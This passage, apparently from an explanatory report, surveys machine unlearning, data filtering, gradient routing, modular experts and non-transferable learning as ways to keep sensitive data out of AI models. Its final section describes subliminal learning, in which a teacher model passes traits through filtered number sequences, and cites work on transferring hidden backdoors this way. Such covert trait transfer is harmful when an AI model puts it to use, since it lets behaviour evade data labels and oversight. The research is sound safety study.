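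Privacy requests call for untraining. If 500 past applicants withdraw their CVs from a hiring model, the model would still learn from the other applicants' CVs that people with gaps in their employment tended to get lower ratings. Retraining without the 500 would leave the inference about illness intact. An unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would also leave it intact, even though the method would have succeeded by the standard definition.

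Habbati and colleagues observed this in image classifiers. They removed one class of photographs at a time and tested how well the class could still be recognised from the model's representations, given a few examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 fairly specific classes, even full retraining did little to make the removed class harder to recognise, apparently because features learned from similar classes were enough.

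To remove a concept, a method would have to produce a model that matches one trained without any example of it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a developer may be unable to list all of these examples, and that some abilities have no natural set of examples, such as edge detection, which a vision model can learn from almost any picture. Inferring illness from a CV seems similar. Any CV with dates in it can contribute to that ability, so the complete forget set would be most of the training data.

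Trying to remove a concept by unlearning only a sample of its examples is risky. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which developers knew only some of the corrupted records in a training set. Methods designed to remove known records failed badly at removing the full effect of the corruption. A company that has lost track of which records came from the hospital would face the same problem.

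### Facts that follow from other facts

Language models store many facts about the same people, and an unlearned fact may follow from the ones that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains. In the paper's example, a model no longer retains the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but it does retain the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. The removed fact follows from these two by the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's, which ignores stepchildren.

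The researchers taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then tried to remove 55 of the facts, one at a time, using gradient ascent and three other methods. For each target fact, they found minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction of the target. *Recall* is the share of such a set the method removed, and *accuracy* is the share of all other facts the model still knew.

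Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. Losing 23% of the other facts is a lot for removing one, although blocking every deduction of that fact could require removing more than ten. The larger models did somewhat better than the smaller ones, but all four are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

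Related facts create the same dilemma in unlearning that proxies create in a table of customers. If a developer removes the fact that someone has diabetes but leaves the fact that this person takes insulin, the diagnosis is still easy to infer. If the developer removes the insulin too, a pharmacy that may lawfully use the prescription loses information it needs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise warns that someone can reconstruct a removed fact by asking indirect questions. It adds that models often have low confidence in facts about obscure people, and that a test that ignores this can overstate how much an unlearning method achieved. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that works backwards from the target fact to find the premises that support it, so that the developer can remove only those.

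Information can also return through the prompt, a problem that Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning" in 2024. Suppose a developer has removed all of a language model's knowledge of the link between employment gaps and illness. An employer can supply it again by explaining the link or including a few past cases in the prompt, and a capable model can then apply it to the next CV. Changing the weights cannot prevent this, because the information is in the input.

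### Learning what retraining would have learned

In the cases so far, even retraining may leave a proxy in place. In other cases, retraining would remove the proxy, but a method that needs less computation does not. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct such a case mathematically in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*.

Each record in their setup contains a shortcut, a single number that gives the right answer throughout the data, and a core feature, the product of two other numbers. In the retained records, the sign of the product matches the answer. In the forget set, a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the sign is reversed and the product is larger, by just enough to cancel its correlation with the answer over the whole dataset. A model trained on all the data therefore learns only the shortcut. Removing the forget set makes the core feature informative, and a retrained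 model comes to rely on it almost entirely.

Dolgova and colleagues then compare how strongly each model represents the two features. Under retraining, the ratio of shortcut to core feature falls towards zero. Under random-label unlearning, it settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the forget set is 1% of the data, the ratio is $0.99/0.02=49.5$, so the shortcut still dominates. Training on the retained data at the same time doesn't change the ratio. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance, but in some conditions it takes nearly as long as retraining, which removes the reason for using it.

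If the shortcut were employment gaps and the core feature a legitimate sign of skill, an employer who used random labels to unlearn the disputed 1% would still have a model that judges people by their gaps. The dataset is unusual because of the exact cancellation, so the result proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common. It also shows that unlearning can require a model to learn a feature it never had, as well as to remove what it learned.

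The same paper tests eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, using them to remove a fifth of the classes in CIFAR-100. The researchers froze each model's representation and trained a new classifier on it to recognise 102 kinds of flowers. The new classifier's accuracy was 90.3% with the retrained model's representation and ranged from 89.7% down to 75.5%, for the random labels method, with the unlearned models' representations.

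These figures measure whether useful features survived, not how well the methods forget. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, also scored 89.7%, and the best-scoring method produced a representation very close to the original's. The low-scoring methods had lost features that retraining would have kept. Putting missing features back into the representation of one of these methods restored most of its lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

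### What remains inside

Developers usually check unlearning by looking at a model's answers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that two models can give identical answers and still have different representations. To look for such differences in practice, they made image classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and compared them with ten models retrained without that class. The last column of the table shows how similar each model's representations of the forgotten class are to those of the retrained models, where 1 is the maximum.

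| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class, % | Accuracy on other classes, % | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.80 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.60 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 97.9 | 0.09 |

The three unlearning methods at the bottom look about as good as retraining when judged by the models' answers. But when judged by similarity, the SSD model is barely closer to the retrained models than the original is, and the other two are further away.

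A model's representation can differ from a retrained model's without containing leftover information about the class, so Yong and colleagues also measured how quickly each model could relearn the class from a few examples. A model that has lost the class should take about as long as a retrained one. Seven of the ten retrained models relearned it, in 44 to 48 passes through the data. SSD took only 25 to 35 passes and remained more accurate on the other classes, which is fairly good evidence that it still contained some information about the class. SCRUB took 4 or 5 passes but forgot all the other classes, which makes its speed hard to interpret. Amnesiac, whose representation differed most from the retrained models', did not relearn the class in any of three runs.

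Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn, a widely used method, left a larger residue. SalUn trains the model on random labels for the forget set, updating only the weights that seem most relevant to that set. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class remained about 52 percentage points easier to recover from the representation than after retraining. A random selection of the same number of weights did equally well, and about 92% of the training signal for forgetting went to the last layers whichever weights were selected. In language models, too, behaviour that seems forgotten can return when training continues, which Xu and colleagues investigate in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026).

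Hsu and colleagues looked for traces that appear without any further training. They changed the images in a forget set too slightly for a person to notice and checked which versions the models still classified correctly. For over 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, the unlearned model recognised altered versions more often than a retrained model did, which they call residual knowledge. Even a certificate with small positive values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ does not exclude such disagreements. They call the problem inevitable for high-dimensional data, but their theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is strange for models that are supposed to be nearly the same. They also present a fine-tuning method that suppresses residual knowledge.

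### When unlearning is enough

Unlearning works best when the disputed data are the only source of an ability. Triantafillou and colleagues note that removing records is the same as removing a concept if the forget set contains every example of that concept. Suppose a company trains a general voice model on lawful recordings and on the hospital's recordings of patients, which are the only examples labelled as depressed speech. Retraining without the hospital's recordings would leave a model with no trained ability to diagnose depression, and an exact unlearning method would have the same result. This would enforce the restriction on reuse inside the model, which a purpose label on the weights cannot do.

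Even then, the general model's representations may contain much of what a detector needs. Someone with a small labelled dataset could train a new detector on those representations, as Song and Shmatikov did when they turned a gender classifier into one that identifies people.

To remove residues such as those in SSD and SalUn, a company can distil the unlearned model into a new one. The new network starts from random weights and learns to imitate the unlearned model's answers, so information that never affects those answers has no obvious way to reach it. Distillation takes more computation than adjusting the old weights, and the company must choose the imitation data carefully, because the new network will learn the forgotten material from any answer that still reveals it. Distillation also preserves proxies, so if the old hiring model gives people lower scores for gaps in employment, the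 new one will too.

A regulator would also need a way to check that a company has unlearned the data. With sharded training, the company can document which records went into which model and show that it retrained the right ones. Approximate methods don't produce such records. Yong and colleagues needed ten retrained models to establish how much retrained models normally vary, and they stress that falling within that range does not prove a model forgot the data. A company able to retrain its model ten times for an audit could instead retrain it once without the data and use the result.

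## Separating data and uses by architecture

Developers who expect to have to remove some data from a model can prepare before training. The simplest way is data filtering, which leaves the documents out of the training set. This excludes them as completely as full retraining, the standard researchers use to judge unlearning, but each combination of permitted data needs its own model. A hospital that wanted patient records in its doctors' model but not in its recruiters' model would have to train both.

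Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents. But only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant, and using it means discarding over 8% of the training data.

### Routing what a model learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on all the data but controls which weights learn from which examples. The developer gives each example a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the gradients on their way back through the network. A zero blocks the gradient, so the example cannot change the weights behind that point. The prediction still uses the whole network. After training, the developer deletes the region that learned from the restricted data.

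In one test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and rebuilt the images from it. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that favours small codes. A new decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Filtering would not have achieved this, because when the researchers trained a network on only half of the digits, its codes still contained enough information to rebuild the other half.

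Routing can also collect information that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a language model's representation, and Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same number. The researchers call this *absorption*. Once a region contains features that are useful for a topic, it also improves predictions on related text, which leaves less error for other weights to learn from. A developer who misses some of the restricted documents may therefore still be able to delete most of what the model learned from them.

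### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients partway through the network, which also disturbs the training of earlier layers. The new method lets the gradients through and cancels only the weight updates.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they reserved a small set of weights, $\theta_{\text{bio}}$, for the subject. An article labelled as biology changes only those:

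$$\theta_{\text{bio}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{bio}}-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{bio}}}L,\qquad \theta_{\text{rest}}\leftarrow\theta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ the size of the step. For a tenth of the other articles, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train everything as usual. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

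Shilov and colleagues compared this with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows the percentage less computation an ordinary model would have needed to perform equally well. A high percentage means the method removed a lot of knowledge.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
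|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95 | 96 | 99 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7 | 67 | 38 |
| Other topics | −10 | −15 | 5 |

The filters have negative numbers for other topics because the computation freed by filtering went to those topics. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but lost about 5% of the computation on general knowledge. It also damaged neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did, which would be a serious drawback for a hospital.

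Its main advantage appears when labels are missing. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leak of less than 1%. With filtering, the unlabelled stories would have had their full effect. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

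Removal also held up fairly well under further training. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance on the subject, the same as after strict filtering. A model needed only 13 million after a conventional unlearning method.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. It added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so that one training run produces a model for every combination of the four. When half of the labels were missing, a model with one module removed performed on that module's subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data matched one 85% of the way through.

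In that experiment, however, the restricted data also updated the shared weights about half the time. A model with the module switched off has therefore still learned from those data, even if it performs like one that has not. This would matter to a regulator who objects to the use of the data, whatever the model can do afterwards.

### A switch for each data owner

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), separates data more strictly. It is a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, first train a model on public data. Each data owner receives a copy, adds one expert and trains only that expert and its entry in the router, with everything else frozen. The owners then hand over their experts but keep their data. Because all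 of them trained alongside the same frozen model, their experts can work together. For a token with representation $x$, a layer of the combined model computes

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen experts}} w_i(x)\,M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is an expert and $w_i(x)$ the weight the router gives it. Deleting an expert and its router entry removes that owner's contribution from the sum, without retraining.

The researchers simulated seven data owners, with data such as news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Averaged over 31 tasks, the public model scored 42.4 and the model with all the experts scored 52.4. In a smaller test with three owners, though, FlexOlmo scored lower than a model trained on the pooled data with about twice the computation (47.8 versus 51.5).

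Permission to use data thus becomes a model setting. A hospital could switch its expert on for diagnosis and off for hiring, whereas Meta's purpose labels cover a whole model. But anyone who has the expert's weights can switch it back on, so the hospital would be safer if it never gave the weights to an employer.

The frozen parts contain nothing from the owners' data. However, an optional last step tunes all the router entries together on public documents that resemble each owner's data, and deleting an expert later does not undo this tuning. *MetaMoE* (2026) also points out that FlexOlmo initializes each router entry by averaging representations of the owner's private documents, and that sharing this average reveals something about those documents.

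The experts themselves can leak text. Shi and colleagues gave the models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many the models completed almost word for word. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained on those data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

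### What the remaining data still teach

As with unlearning, removing an owner's data removes an ability only if the remaining data do not teach it. In mathematics, the public FlexOlmo model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so nearly all of the ability came from the experts. In news writing, the public model already scored 76.0, compared with 80.7 for the full model, even though the researchers had removed news articles from the public data. A newspaper could withdraw its articles by withdrawing its expert, but the model would keep most of its ability to write news.

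Roland and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out all those about deadlines. The model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. In their tests on real-world subjects, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn what is specific to a subject.

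Proxies are harder to handle because the remaining data still indicate the forbidden attribute. If an employer routes all health records to one module and then deletes that module, the result is at best equivalent to a model retrained without those records, which can still penalise applicants for gaps in employment.

Absorption might help if the health module also came to handle employment gaps, much as the number for California came to represent Texas. None of these experiments tested this. The employer would also lose what the gaps reveal about experience. Cloud and colleagues call capabilities that overlap like this *entangled* and acknowledge removing one may necessarily harm the other. Roland and colleagues likewise think clean separation may be impossible in such cases, whatever the method.

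### Training a model to fail elsewhere

Modules can enforce the restriction on reuse when the permitted and forbidden uses need different abilities. But an employer who wants to run the depression detector on applicants needs the same ability as the hospital, so there is no module to remove. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would use the law to bind such a model to its purpose. In non-transferable learning, developers instead try to train the model to work on one kind of data and fail on others. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system that a company trains on adults and wants to be useless for teenagers.

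Their method minimises

$$L=L_S-\min\big(1,\;0.1\,L_A\,L_{\text{dis}}\big).$$

$L_S$ is the model's error on permitted data and $L_A$ is its error on barred data. $L_{\text{dis}}$ grows with the distance between the representations of the two kinds of data. Training therefore reduces the error on permitted data, increases it on barred data and pushes the representations apart. The cap of 1 keeps the second goal from outweighing the first.

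An ordinary network trained on digits with varied backgrounds also recognised 97.0% of plain digits. After non-transferable training, it recognised only 11.7% of plain digits, close to guessing, while its accuracy on digits with varied backgrounds fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to work only on images that carry a faint added pattern. One recognised 98.5% of digits with the pattern and 11.6% of those without it. They did not try to make the pattern hard to forge, so someone who discovered it could add it to any image.

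Forgery is part of a more general problem, which is that a model has access to its inputs but not to the purpose behind them. A detector trained this way might fail on interview recordings because they sound different from clinic recordings. If a company recorded applicants under conditions similar to a clinic's, the detector would work.

The method can also conflict with the restriction on information. To fail for teenagers, the recommender has to represent whether a user is a teenager, or something close to it. Adversarial training and concept erasure try to remove this kind of information.

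*SOPHON* (2024) points out another weakness, that fine-tuning restores the performance earlier methods had suppressed. Its method simulates fine-tuning during the original training and penalises the model for doing well on the barred task after each simulated step. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods, including SOPHON. On average over nine datasets, the methods reduced accuracy on permitted data by 4 to 13 percentage points. None reliably survived further training, which could restore much of the suppressed performance, in some cases using only permitted data.

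These methods therefore make casual reuse harder, but do not reliably stop someone who has the weights and some suitable data. Removing a module works better against further training because most of the knowledge is gone, but overlearned features in the rest of the model may still make a new detector easier to train.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gradient routing and filtering both need labels, which usually describe what a document is about. Such labels would miss *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and a different group of colleagues discovered in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment and investigated its cause in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

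The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers and discard any answer that refers to the animal. They fine-tune a student, which is another copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked, the student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than before, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

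The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues explain that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also changes its preferences. In a different model, the same preference corresponds to a different direction and affects the numbers differently. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

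*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the weights, and not with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The paper notes that the 2025 study also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Most experiments have transferred simple preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites others that transferred capabilities and hidden backdoors, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait can miss. These results don't show that a patient's record could pass from one model to another this way. It is more plausible that a learned tendency could, such as giving lower scores to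 people who seem depressed.

FlexOlmo's experts all start from the same public weights, so they meet the shared-initialisation condition. If a company used a model containing the hospital's expert to generate training data for another expert, the tendency might remain even after the company switched off the hospital's expert. FlexOlmo trains whole experts, which may prevent the effect, but *FlexMoRE* (2026), a follow-up, also allows low-rank ones. Nobody seems to have tested either design for the effect.

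A classifier that sorts documents by subject would not flag the generated data. Meta's Policy Zones could do better, because the numbers would inherit the label of the model that produced them. Because the effect depends on shared initialisation, companies that distil an unlearned model have another reason to start the new network from random weights.
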